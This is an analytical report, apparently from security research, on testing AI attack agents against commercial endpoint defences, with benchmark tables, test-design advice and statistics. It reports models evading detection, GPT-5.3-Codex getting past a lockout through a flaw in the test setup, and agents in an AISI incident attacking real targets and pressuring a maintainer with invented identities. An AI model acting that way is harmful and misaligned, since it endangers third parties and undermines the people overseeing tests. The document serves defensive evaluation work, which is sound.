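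In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports, GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, had an average success rate of 49% on evasion, and its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, had 53%. The table continues the series with figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and from OpenAI's system cards. Figures in brackets are Irregular's later scores for the same model.

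| Model | Evasion | Network attack | Software weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 49% (52%) | 79% (68%) | 80% (75%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 48% | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% (51%) | 98% (94%) | 91% (85%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% | 100% |

Scores in the other two columns rise to 100%, but evasion scores stay between 48% and 56%. That spread probably means little, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs by five points between two of Irregular's reports. Irregular calls the evasion result for GPT-6 Astra "essentially unchanged" from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

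GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 medium and hard tasks across the three groups at least once. Their evasion scores averaged near one half because they often failed on repeat attempts at the same tasks, not because they could never solve half of the tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of its 22 tasks at least once. The two it never solved must have been evasion tasks, because it scored 100% in the other two groups. Although it is a stronger model than its predecessor, it was, if anything, slightly worse at avoiding detection, but two tasks are too few to establish a decline.

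Unreliability hurts an intruder more when the defender can respond. Suppose an intrusion needs three evasions in a row, each with an independent 52% chance of success. All three would succeed about 14% of the time (0.52³). If the defence only records activity, a failed evasion is logged, but if it isolates machines, the first failure may end the attack. An attacker who can try many companies may still find 14% acceptable.

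This may also explain why GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 uninterrupted runs on Zero Energy despite scoring 52% on evasion. Nobody there was watching for alerts, so a noisy step may have had no consequences unless the endpoint protection itself reacted.

Irregular does not name the monitoring tools in its evasion tasks or say whether they could isolate a machine, so the scores are evidence about detection and only indirectly about containment. Irregular also remarks that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when a task required quick decisions. This is more directly relevant to containment, because an agent that has just lost an account or a machine has to decide quickly what to do next. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* named operational security, the practice of not giving oneself away, as a limit on what GPT-5.5 could do in the real world.

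### A scenario that locks the agent out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) introduced "EDR Evasion", a scenario in OpenAI's own cyber ranges. The agent has to reach a second machine, learn what the network's defences detect, and finish its task without triggering too many alerts. If it triggers too many at once, the scenario temporarily locks it out.

OpenAI gives each model 16 trials at a scenario and records a pass if at least one succeeds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex all failed EDR Evasion, the defended scenario, though GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios in the set. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had also failed EDR Evasion, while passing 11 of the 15.

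Sixteen failures don't rule out a true success rate as high as 17% (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). But four models in a row failed, and OpenAI's pass mark is generous, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the scenario was beyond the company's early-2026 models in its set-up.

In its first attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex gained the privileges it needed but raised so many alerts that the scenario stopped it from completing the task. It then reached the goal through an oversight in the test's own infrastructure. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model tried similar approaches without success, and the published result is a fail.

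Whether that first success should count depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI was testing whether the model could stay below the alert limit, which it failed to do, so a fail is the right score. But real companies also make mistakes when they install security software, and OpenAI calls the model's behaviour "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The model would have passed a test of whether it could defeat a carelessly installed defence.

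OpenAI describes only detection rules and a lockout in this scenario, not the commercial EDR product its name suggests. In the same document, OpenAI says its ranges don't yet represent a hardened target whose defences and monitoring could discover and disrupt a model. EDR Evasion is therefore closer to a fixed script than to vendor automation. Its lockout is also milder than Microsoft's isolation, which usually lasts until a person lifts it.

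OpenAI has released several stronger models since March, including the two that solved Zero Energy, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's failure is weak evidence of what they can do. OpenAI's tests have also changed. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a separate group of evaluations for the "Critical" level of cyber capability, one above the "High" level that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

The lockout resembles a very simple SOAR playbook, with one condition (too many alerts) and one action. But OpenAI does not say that a SOAR product ran it, and AISI's account of its cloud exercise mentions no playbook. A company's playbook could do much more than the lockout, such as disabling an account in every system that accepts it. Neither test can show how an AI attack agent would fare against such a playbook.

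### Decoys and host defences in a university benchmark

The OpenAI scenario is small and private. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of ranges that anyone can download. Researchers at Fudan University in China built eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. Some of the ranges add anti-virus software, EDR-like defences, or a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour. Some also contain honeypots, which are decoys that look like useful machines or files but have no real purpose, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder.

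In these ranges the agent already has a way into the network and tries to spread from there, a stage called post-exploitation. Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems with the same prompts and step limits. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex coding tool, completed 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. If each of the 156 machines counts as one task, those shares are about 49 and 72 machines.

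The agents got past some of the host defences, but they also triggered decoys and left warning signs. They were inconsistent from run to run and often failed at attacks with many steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems "are not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

The decoys could matter more to automated response than the other warnings do. Unlike most single alerts, contact with a decoy is strong evidence of an attack, because staff have no reason to open one. A product could therefore start isolation at the first contact, without waiting for more signs. If agents as capable as GPT-5.5 keep triggering decoys, a company might benefit more from adding a few of them than from adjusting its thresholds.

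GPT-5.5's overall score of 31.7% can't show how much the defences hindered it, because it combines results from defended and undefended ranges. Separate scores would help only a little, because the eight ranges also differ in other ways. If GPT-5.5 did worse on the defended ones, the cause could be the anti-virus software or a larger network with a longer route through it. GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks when it was given hints, but that could be either because defences stopped it or because it lost its way in a long attack.

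### The same attack with and without a defender

To measure a defence, researchers need to run the same attack on the same network without the defence and then with it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with AI defenders, so their experiment is a useful contrast, although it did not test any vendor's automated response. Their overall figures fell from 41–100% to 0–55%, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because the first includes networks on which nobody ran a defender. The table shows networks that the researchers tested both ways.

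| Network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice network, 6 machines | All hidden strings found | None found |
| Practice network, 30 machines | All hidden strings found | None found |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines taken over | None taken over |
| Enterprise scenario | 11 of 13 machines taken over | About 6 taken over |

The figure of six comes from the researchers' statement that the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. The 55% seems to be six as a share of the 11 machines the attacker took over when it was alone, because six is only 46% of the 13 machines on the network. The defender also slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier pace on this network, which would help a company whose staff arrive in the morning.

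These defenders could do far more than an EDR product on its default settings. In every arrangement tested, they could secure machines during the attack, as well as watch for intruders and respond to them. The researchers tried three arrangements on the practice networks: one defender at a point that much of the traffic has to pass through, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with full control of all the machines. The zeros in the first two rows come from whichever arrangement worked best.

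Much of the effect may therefore have come from preventing break-ins rather than containing them. Each session on the practice networks lasted 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two defender models, finished its first round of securing machines in 4 to 15 minutes. An attacker that reaches a machine after the defender has closed its weaknesses never gets in. At a real company, an agent that changed the settings of 30 machines in 15 minutes could also break the programs that staff depend on.

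The second defender, a smaller model called alias2-mini, is meant to run on a company's own hardware. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the practice networks and in the military scenario. In the enterprise scenario, it detected the attacker ten times faster and removed malware that Claude Opus 4.6 had left in place. The attacker still took control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers attribute this to critical failures by the model, which did not replace the passwords the attacker could use and locked itself out.

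Although alias2-mini detected attacks very quickly, its enforcement failed. An organisation choosing a security product by detection speed would have preferred the defender that lost 11 machines to the one that lost six.

The military scenario is harder to interpret. The researchers say that the network's existing protections sustained alias2-mini's defence there. But those protections were not enough on their own, since the attacker took over all 16 machines when no defender was present. Perhaps the defender only needed to correct a few weak points in an otherwise secure network, in which case the drop from 16 compromised machines to none would be due as much to the network as to the model.

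CYBER RANGES, which supplied the military and enterprise scenarios, also has a commercial interest because it sells such exercises. Some of its staff are among the researchers, who argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve. However, the researchers also published alias2-mini's failure in the enterprise scenario, which counts in favour of their account.

### Detection, prevention and containment side by side

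The table lists these tests alongside the Defender experiment and Zero Energy. Microsoft Defender is the only named commercial product in the table recorded as cutting off an account, and its test is the only one without a published result for the attacker.

| Test | Detection | Prevention | Containment | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cloud exercise | One system flagged nothing, the other flagged some behaviour | None reported | None reported | Reached other users' data |
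| Irregular, evasion tasks | Models avoided it about half the time | No separate score | No separate score | 48% to 56% success |
| OpenAI, EDR Evasion | Early GPT-5.3-Codex attempts raised too many alerts | None described | Temporary lockout | Four models failed |
| Liu and colleagues, eight ranges | Agents triggered decoys and left warnings | Agents got past some host defences | Not separable in the overall score | GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of tasks |
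| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders | Ten times faster with the smaller model on one network | Defenders secured machines during the attack | Failed on one network when passwords stayed valid | No machines on one network, about 6 of 13 on another |
| Prinos and Brush, Microsoft Defender | About 207,000 alerts | 51 rule blocks | 4,707 blocks, nearly all against one account | Not published |
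| AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | GPT-6 models solved all 23 completed runs |

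## How should a test that uses a vendor's product be run and reported?

A test of an AI attack agent against a commercial security product should report, for every run, what the product did and how far the agent got. Prinos and Brush, and AISI, each published mainly one of the two. Getting both takes more preparation, because the testers have to know that the product was working and that nothing left over from an earlier run was helping it.

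### Choose the settings, then prove that the product works

Testers should first decide what kind of organisation the range represents, because that determines the settings. A small firm on Microsoft's edition for small businesses can only use full automation. If the range represents a large company that exempts its production servers from automated response, it needs the same exemptions. Testers should write the settings down before the first run, so that they aren't tempted to adjust them after an unexpected result.

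A lab can't reproduce every feature of a vendor's product, so readers need a list of what was left out to judge how closely the defender resembles the one a customer runs. Prinos and Brush left out Microsoft's web filtering because nobody in their lab browsed the web, and the controls on removable drives because cloud-hosted machines have no removable drives. Both omissions make sense for an attack that spreads over the network.

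Before each experiment, which could take up to four hours, Prinos and Brush's software ran seven checks. These included checking that every machine was reachable and still enrolled in Defender. Such checks can show that the product is installed, but not that it will contain an attack.

To check that the product can contain an attack, testers can run a known one that it ought to stop. On a range modelled on the imaginary firm, a fixed script could start a harmless stand-in for malware on the clerk's laptop and then try to log in to the file server as the administrator. If the laptop stays online, the cause could be a faulty installation, a missing licence or a product that doesn't contain attacks of this kind. The testers need to find out which before they bring in the AI agent. Otherwise, the agent might succeed only because the product could never have isolated a machine. The public results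 from Zero Energy don't rule this out.

The script should run again at the end of the series, and also in the middle if the series is long. If the product isolates the laptop within two minutes on Monday but never isolates it on Friday, either the vendor has changed something, as Prinos and Brush suspected Microsoft had, or the lab has. The results from the two days then shouldn't be averaged together.

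### Give the range some users

In a test range with no users, a product that isolates each machine at its first alert would look like the best defender. To account for mistaken containment, testers can add scripted users who log in, open documents and send files to one another, plus an administrator who runs maintenance jobs late at night. They can then count each time the product isolates a machine or locks an account that the agent never used, and record how long the restriction lasted.

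The test should include some days with no attacker. During an attack, it can be hard to tell whether the product restricted an innocent account by mistake or as a reasonable precaution, but when no attacker is on the network, every containment is a false positive.

Scripted users are a rough substitute for real ones. They may keep more regular hours than people do, and a product that a vendor tuned on real customers could flag them too often or too rarely. The count is therefore better for comparing two settings on the same range than for predicting how often the product would isolate a company's laptop by mistake.

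### Run three settings in rotation

| Setting | What the software does | What the runs measure |
|---|---|---|
| Automation off | Detects and logs, but isolates no machine and locks no account | How far the agent gets, and how many alerts it raises on the way |
| Default | Whatever the vendor switches on | How much automated response changes the result for a customer who leaves the settings alone |
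| Tightened | The default plus stricter rules that a careful company could tolerate | How much more protection a customer gets for the extra work |

Testers should take care with the "off" condition for Microsoft's product, because attack disruption still acts on the "Semi" levels. They should keep blocking rules the same in "off" and "default", or the comparison will mix prevention with containment. If the budget allows, they can tighten one setting at a time. Prinos and Brush recommend this kind of experiment and also suggest varying the exclusions and the attacker's starting account.

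Testers should run each of the three settings once per round, in random order, so that any vendor update during the test is spread across all three. If all the "off" runs came first and the "tightened" runs last, an update halfway through would look like an effect of the settings.

Between runs, the testers restore every machine from a saved image. They also clear the state stored in the vendor's service, including open alerts, risk ratings, isolated machines and contained accounts. Prinos and Brush's checks only warned about old alerts and let the run start. Blocking the run would be safer, since a spoiled run is worse than a delayed one. Microsoft required a person to release each contained account by hand, so someone should confirm before every run that the accounts have been released.

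### Put the two logs side by side

The main output of each run is a timeline that sets the product's actions beside the agent's own record. This invented extract follows an agent through the imaginary firm:

| Time | Agent's record | Product's record | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:52 | Program starts on the laptop | Medium-severity alert | Detected but not stopped |
| 19:20 | Login to the file server succeeds | Nothing | Missed, or logged late |
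| 19:24 | Laptop loses its connection | Isolates the laptop | Contained |
| 19:31 | Program fails on the file server | Nothing | A broken tool, or an unlogged block |
| 19:40 | Begins copying customer records | High-severity alert | Detected but not stopped |

Someone reading only the product's log would see that the laptop was isolated and might count the run as a success for the defence. But according to the agent's record, the agent had reached the file server four minutes before the isolation and carried on from there.

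Matching the two records requires clocks that agree and a time window that allows for quirks such as Defender's hourly limit on rule events. Prinos and Brush also collected Windows' own logs from each machine, because some events did not reliably reach Microsoft's searchable log. Keeping the raw files lets other researchers repeat the matching with a different window.

They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to help inspect the records, but calculated the totals with ordinary scripts, which give the same answer every time. This division of work is sensible for records this long. The totals should include how many machines and accounts the product contained, since one contained account can generate hundreds of blocks.

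### Realism needs a connection, and safety argues against one

Everything so far assumes that the product can reach its vendor. Commercial products depend on the vendor's cloud for many of the capabilities worth testing, but an AI agent might escape a test range that is connected to the internet.

AISI learned about this risk in July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published the following month, it had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations.

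Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and says its investigation has found no resulting harm.

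AISI had given the agents the connection, so they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI attributes their behaviour mainly to persistence in trying to solve the range. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, although some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

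This matters when a test uses a vendor's product, because a working product makes the agent's task harder and sometimes impossible. Testers who give an agent internet access and then let the product cut the agent off from the range would recreate two of the conditions behind the incident.

The incident also created a measurement problem, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files online that later agents working on the same challenge found and used. Resetting the range doesn't remove this material, so later runs may start with help from earlier ones.

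AISI said it would grant internet access only where somebody could justify it, build finer network controls into its ranges, and monitor runs live so that it could block an action as it happened. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on this work, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*. It kept internet access off for the Zero Energy tests.

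Other testers face the same problem. CyberScoop reports that on the day AISI disclosed its incident, OpenAI acknowledged that both AISI and Irregular had recently reported incidents.

### What does an offline product lose?

Running a test offline cuts the product off from new information about malware. Microsoft's attack disruption also loses its cloud evidence, and its isolation commands never reach the machines because the machines never reconnect. The testers lose the vendor's searchable log, which holds much of their record of the defence. Software on the machine can probably still block a program that it recognises without the cloud, so an offline test may still be a fair test of prevention while testing very little containment.

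| Connection | What the defender can do | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Everything that a customer's product can do | Highest: the agent can contact anyone |
| Vendor's service only | Nearly everything, if the testers permit every address the product needs | Lower: one route out, which leads to a live commercial service |
| None | What the software on each machine can decide and do alone | Lowest |

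A product can still contain an attacker without some of its cloud features. Defender did so in Prinos and Brush's lab with cloud-delivered protection off but the link to Defender's service open. Turning that protection off mainly deprived them of Microsoft's latest judgement of unfamiliar files, and that loss could matter a great deal against an agent that writes its own tools.

The setup in the middle row is probably the best compromise for most tests of containment. The protected machines may contact only the vendor, the attacker's machine has no outside route, and a firewall beyond the agent's reach enforces both rules. Tools that the agent might otherwise download can be on its machine from the start, as they were on Zero Energy's. The finer controls that AISI is building would suit this arrangement. The protected machines still connect to a service that other customers rely on, so the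 testers need the vendor's agreement, live monitoring and a rule for when to stop. The agent's instructions should also state which systems are off limits, a step AISI had not thought necessary before July.

If the range has to stay offline, the testers can find out how that limits the product by running the script of the known attack twice, once with the product connected and once without. The connected run is much less risky than one with an AI agent because a fixed script takes only the steps written into it. If the product isolates the laptop only when connected, the agent's offline results can be used to judge prevention but not automatic isolation.

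Automatic isolation would still work without an outside connection if the product were managed from a server inside the range, but this defence would be less typical of what companies run.

### What ten runs can establish

Suppose the agent reaches its goal in all ten runs against one setting. If its true success rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in ten is p¹⁰. An exact 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower bound is the value of p at which ten out of ten would happen 2.5% of the time:

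p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

If the agent succeeds in all ten runs, the data are compatible with a true success rate from about 69% to 100%. If it fails all ten, the same calculation with (1 − p)¹⁰ in place of p¹⁰ gives an upper bound of about 31% on its true success rate.

Some testers care only about the lower bound and put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which raises the lower bound for ten successes to 74%. Either choice is defensible if the report says which one it uses. More runs raise the bound slowly, and it takes 36 successes in a row to push the two-sided lower bound above 90%.

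Testers who plan ten runs per setting should expect to detect only large effects. Suppose the agent succeeds in ten of ten runs with automation off and in six of ten at the default setting. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 9% of the time. With five successes at the default, the figure falls to about 3%.

The same arithmetic applies to false containments. Suppose ten scripted users work for ten days and the product never cuts one off by mistake. After those 100 user-days, the upper bound on the error rate is still 3.6% per user per day (1 − 0.025^(1/100)). At a firm with 300 staff, that would be about 11 false containments a day. The true rate is probably far lower, since no company would keep a product that made that many mistakes, but a test this small can't show that.

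All these intervals describe one agent, on one network, against one configuration, in the week of the test. They don't cover uncertainty about how the agent would perform against next month's version of the product or at a different company. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that, in AI evaluation generally, testers can make statistical predictions about tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Ten runs on a single range are not a sample of organisations, so it would be a misreading to conclude that the agent beats this product at least 69% of the time.

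The calculation also fails if the runs aren't independent. If an account contained on Tuesday is still contained on Wednesday, Wednesday's result partly depends on Tuesday's. The same is true if one agent leaves a file online for the next.

Whether a run fails also depends on the token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so a limit of 50 million would have cut short at least half of the runs. Testers with a fixed budget can use optstop, an open-source tool from AISI that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

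### Cost, licences and the vendor's role

At the median cost on Zero Energy, ten runs at each of three settings, or 30 in total, would cost about $5,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $12,900 with GPT-6 Astra. Time is the bigger constraint. Done one after another, the runs would take 19 days with GPT-6.2 Astra and 53 with GPT-6 Astra, and the product could change several times before they finished. A setting that stops the agent early would shorten the runs.

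Running five copies of the range at once would cut the newer model's total time to about four days. Each copy would probably need its own customer account with the vendor, and therefore its own licences, because alerts from one copy might otherwise affect how the product treats another. Prinos and Brush say Defender XDR requires Microsoft 365 E5, the expensive tier of Microsoft's business subscription, and that the price of commercial tools keeps them out of much academic research.

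Before buying, testers should check whether the licence allows them to attack their own installation and publish the results, since some software licences require the vendor's consent to publish performance tests. The company that hosts the range may have its own rules, and so may any outside service that an agent reaches. GitHub, the code-sharing site involved in AISI's incident, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

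If the vendor's consent is necessary, the testers should get it in writing before the first run, and it shouldn't depend on the results. A vendor that can veto publication will tend to approve the tests its product did well in, and readers won't know how many others it blocked.

The vendor's engineers can still help, since they can spot a faulty installation in minutes and may be able to explain why the product isolated one machine and not another. But they can also tune the product to the test, as vendors can in MITRE's evaluations. A reasonable arrangement is to let the vendor inspect the configuration once, before it learns how the agent will be tested, and then freeze the configuration. The testers would publish any changes the vendor asked for, along with its comments on the results.

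People on the attacker's side can also have a stake in the result, as Prinos and Brush did when they tested with their employer's tool. An AI developer that tests its own model has a similar stake, and so does any laboratory that depends on the developer for early access.

### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Organisation represented | Its size, its mix of laptops and servers, and why these settings suit it |
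| Product | Name, licence tier, software version on the machines, and any feature left out |
| Settings | Automation level, blocking rules and exclusions for each group of runs, with a copy of the policy |
| Dates | Start and end of every run, and any vendor update during the series |
| Connection | What the product, the range and the agent could each reach |
| Known attack | Whether the product contained it, how long that took, and on which dates |
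| Users | Number of scripted users, their activity, and days without an attacker |
| False containments | Number, duration and total user-days |
| Agent | Model version, tools, token and time limits, disabled safeguards, and starting access |
| Resets | What the testers cleared on the machines, at the vendor and outside the range, and who checked it |
| Defensive actions | Alerts, blocks and containments counted separately, with times |
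| Attacker's progress | Machines and accounts taken over, goal reached or not, and progress before and after each containment |
| Gaps in the logs | Actions that appear in only one of the two records |
| Runs | Number started, completed and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion |
| Uncertainty | The interval for each setting, the method, and the configuration and dates it covers |
| Safety | Live monitoring, stopping rules, and any action outside the permitted scope |
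| Interests | Who paid, who supplied the licences, and what the vendor or AI developer saw or changed |

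## What does getting past automated response show, and what does it leave unshown?

An AI attack agent that reaches its goal in ten out of ten runs against a commercial security product gets the same score whether the product never detected it, detected it without acting, or was missing from the machines that mattered. Each case supports a different claim about the agent, and testers can tell them apart only by comparing the agent's log with the product's.

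### Five ways to pass

| Kind of pass | What happened | Claim about the agent | Record that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | The product raised no alert about the agent | Its activity did not match what this product looks for | An empty alert log, from machines where the product had contained a known attack |
| Below the threshold | The product raised alerts but took no action | It gave the product too little evidence to act at this setting | Severity and confidence of each alert, and the threshold for action |
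| Finished first | The product acted after the agent had reached its goal | It was faster than this product on this network | Times of the first alert, the decision, the enforcement and the goal |
| Continued elsewhere | The product contained a machine or account, and the agent carried on from another | It can survive losing part of its access | What the agent held at each containment, and what it did next |
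| Blind product | The product could not see or act on the part of the network that mattered | It can attack a network that nobody is defending | Coverage, licences and exclusions, and a known attack that the product failed to contain |

An alert log can be empty because the agent was stealthy or because the product's installation was faulty. Testers can distinguish the two by running a scripted attack before and after the series. If the product isolated the clerk's laptop both times, an empty log in between is good evidence that the agent's activity did not look suspicious to this product. Without those checks, testers can conclude very little from an empty log.

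Even when an agent really does go undetected, the result applies only to the product tested. In AISI's cloud exercise, one monitoring system flagged none of the agent's activity and another flagged some of it. A tester who had installed only the first would have reported an undetected agent. Going undetected also does not show that the agent was trying to hide, because its steps may have resembled an administrator's ordinary work. To claim deliberate stealth, testers need evidence from the agent's log that it considered which alerts it might raise.

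When an agent stays below the threshold for action, the result depends on where the vendor set that threshold. With a threshold as strict as Microsoft's, many correct alerts never lead to containment. A log with many alerts and few blocks, like Defender's in the NodeZero runs, would be consistent with an agent staying below the threshold. If the product scores its alerts, testers can estimate how close the agent came to being contained. For example, if the agent's most suspicious action scored 95% and the product acts at 99%, a product that acted at 90% would have isolated the machine at that moment, but testers can't tell from the log how the agent would have responded.

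Speed is easier to measure. Say the agent at the imaginary firm finishes copying the customer records at 19:46, and the product isolates the laptop the agent is working from at 19:48. The agent succeeded by a margin of two minutes, and a slightly larger database would have reversed the result, so the margin matters as much as the success. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), in which an AI model imitates five known attacker groups against an AI defender, gives a useful starting point for measuring it. The paper records the time from the attacker's first observable action to the first detection, along with what revealed the attacker. To calculate the margin, testers also need to know when the product decided to respond, when the response took effect and when the agent succeeded.

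Long runs, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, are unlikely to be passes of this kind. If the software isolates a machine two minutes after an alert, a model that works for 15 hours can hardly finish before then, unless the first alert comes near the end.

An agent that carries on after a containment may have detected the loss and found another way forward, or it may already have been working from several machines and never detected it. NodeZero had many other accounts but kept trying the one Defender had contained, which looks more like a tool with spare accounts than one that detected the containment and changed its plan. Liu and colleagues found clearer adaptation in an agent that could quickly regain access after anti-virus software removed the file that provided it. But that was prevention on one machine, which is easier to recover from than the whole machine going offline.

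Getting past a blind product supports roughly the claim AISI made about Claude Mythos Preview after testing it without defenders, that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. The smaller defending model tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had much the same effect as a blind product once it had locked itself out. An agent deserves more credit if it finds the gap itself, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with the oversight in OpenAI's scenario. The agent's log should show whether it recognised the gap or came across it by chance.

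One run can combine several of these outcomes, so testers can sort successful runs with four questions, asked in order:

1. Did the product contain the known attack on these machines? If not, count the run as a pass against a blind product.
2. Did it raise any alert about the agent? If not, the agent went undetected.
3. Did it contain anything? If not, the agent stayed below the threshold. Testers should separately note any action that was still waiting for a person's approval, because then the setting held back the response, not a lack of evidence.
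4. Had the agent already reached its goal by then? If so, it finished first. If not, it continued elsewhere.

Prinos and Brush had their software flag each attack step that succeeded even though an active rule should have stopped it. The same method would not work for containment, because Microsoft does not reveal how Defender decides to contain a particular user.

Sorting the successes can change the result a great deal. Suppose the ten successes are two passes against a blind product, one undetected run, four runs below the threshold, two in which the agent finished first and one in which it continued elsewhere. Without the two blind runs, the agent went undetected in one of the remaining eight. The exact 95% interval for that rate is about 0.3% to 53%, so a report that the agent "evades" the product would rest on a single run.

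### What people might have done

When an attack stays below the threshold, the log holds alerts that nobody read. At the imaginary firm, an analyst who saw the medium-severity alert at 18:52 could have phoned the clerk, learned that she had gone home, and disconnected the laptop. The analyst might equally have missed the alert, since research cited by Prinos and Brush found that analysts spend more than a quarter of their time on false alarms. A test without people can't show which would have happened, so the National Cyber Security Centre's caveat about Zero Energy, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, applies to every such test.

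Analysts can also hunt, which means searching the telemetry for an intruder without waiting for an alert. Hunting matters most after an undetected pass, when there are few other ways to find the agent. It works only if the product recorded the activity, so testers should keep the raw telemetry and could later ask experienced analysts to search it. If the analysts find the agent within an hour, the pass shows a weakness in the product's detections that a staffed SOC might cover. The exercise would still make analysts look better at hunting than they are in practice, because they would know there was something to find.

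A test range can include decoys without people, as some of those built by Liu and colleagues do, but it then lacks a defender who places new decoys in response to the intruder's actions. Agents repeatedly triggered the decoys in those ranges, so leaving out such a defender could weaken the defence significantly.

To remove an intruder from a whole network, a security team first works out which machines and accounts the intruder holds, then cuts them all off at about the same time. If the team cuts them off one by one, the intruder can use those that remain to regain the others. Automated response acts on each machine or account as evidence against it accumulates. In the March intrusion described by Microsoft, this left the intruder with other accounts to use. An agent that continues elsewhere after one containment has therefore not shown that it could survive a planned eviction.

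People also have to decide whether to interrupt the business. A manager might refuse to isolate the file server until someone proves it is compromised. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that in critical settings the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. Weighing that risk can make a human team slower than software, so adding people would not always make the agent's task harder.

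*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a small test in which five people with experience of log analysis did the same intrusion-response task as automated defenders, on a network with simulated users. Three people faced one version of the attacker and two faced another. They watched a monitoring dashboard and chose responses from a fixed list on a web form. Limiting people to the actions available to the automation is a reasonable way to compare judgement. However, it also means the test can't measure the advantage of phoning a colleague or planning how to evict the attacker, and five people are too few to represent SOCs in general.

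None of these tests measures whether an intruder could keep its access for weeks. Liu and colleagues come closest by restarting some machines during a task, so the agent must be able to get back in, but each task has a two-hour limit. Over several weeks, a company replaces laptops, changes passwords and installs updates, and its vendor adds new detections. Any of these could remove an intruder by accident. An agent that wants to follow a company's research for a year would have to survive these changes, though one that wants a single file may not.

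The result may also depend on the network's ordinary traffic. *ZERO-APT* (2026) tests attackers against an AI defender at three strengths. The weakest reads logs with normal activity mixed in, the middle one reads clean logs, and the strongest reads clean logs and has information about the attacker. By this ranking, detection is easier on a test range with no users than in a busy office. An agent that gets past the product on such a range has done so under conditions fairly favourable to detection, but it has not faced a team that has read about its methods.

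### Must an agent beat the automation before it can beat a staffed SOC?

A pass might still be a minimum requirement for beating a staffed SOC, which has analysts as well as the automation. If the analysts can only strengthen the defence, an agent that can't beat the automation alone can't beat both together. The agent's success rate against the automation alone would then be an upper bound, so an agent that succeeds in 40% of runs would succeed in at most 40% once analysts are added.

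The argument assumes that staffed and unstaffed organisations run the same automation. But a company with a night shift may require approval for containment because somebody is there to give it. Each wait gives the attacker time, so an agent could fail against the default settings and succeed against a better-staffed company.

Invented success rates show how large the effect could be. Assume that analysts stop 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

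| Organisation | Agent's success against the software alone | With analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 40% | 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% |
| Containment waits for approval | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% |

The staffed organisation that waits for approval loses 49% of the time, compared with 40% for the unstaffed one on default settings. To match the 40% rate, the staffed organisation's analysts would have to stop about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.70).

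People can also weaken their own automation. An analyst who mistakes a real containment for a false alarm and releases the laptop gives the intruder its access back. An agent may try to talk the analyst into this, much as one agent in AISI's July incident used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. In a range without people, an agent has nobody to deceive, so one that is better at deceiving people than at evading security software would look weaker than it is.

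The necessity argument therefore holds only if the staffed SOC keeps the same product on the same settings and its analysts add to the software's containments without delaying or reversing them. A company can check both conditions from its own settings and its record of released machines. If both hold, the agent's success rate against the automation is a reasonable upper bound for attacks on that company; otherwise, the test result could be too high or too low.

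### When the agent fails

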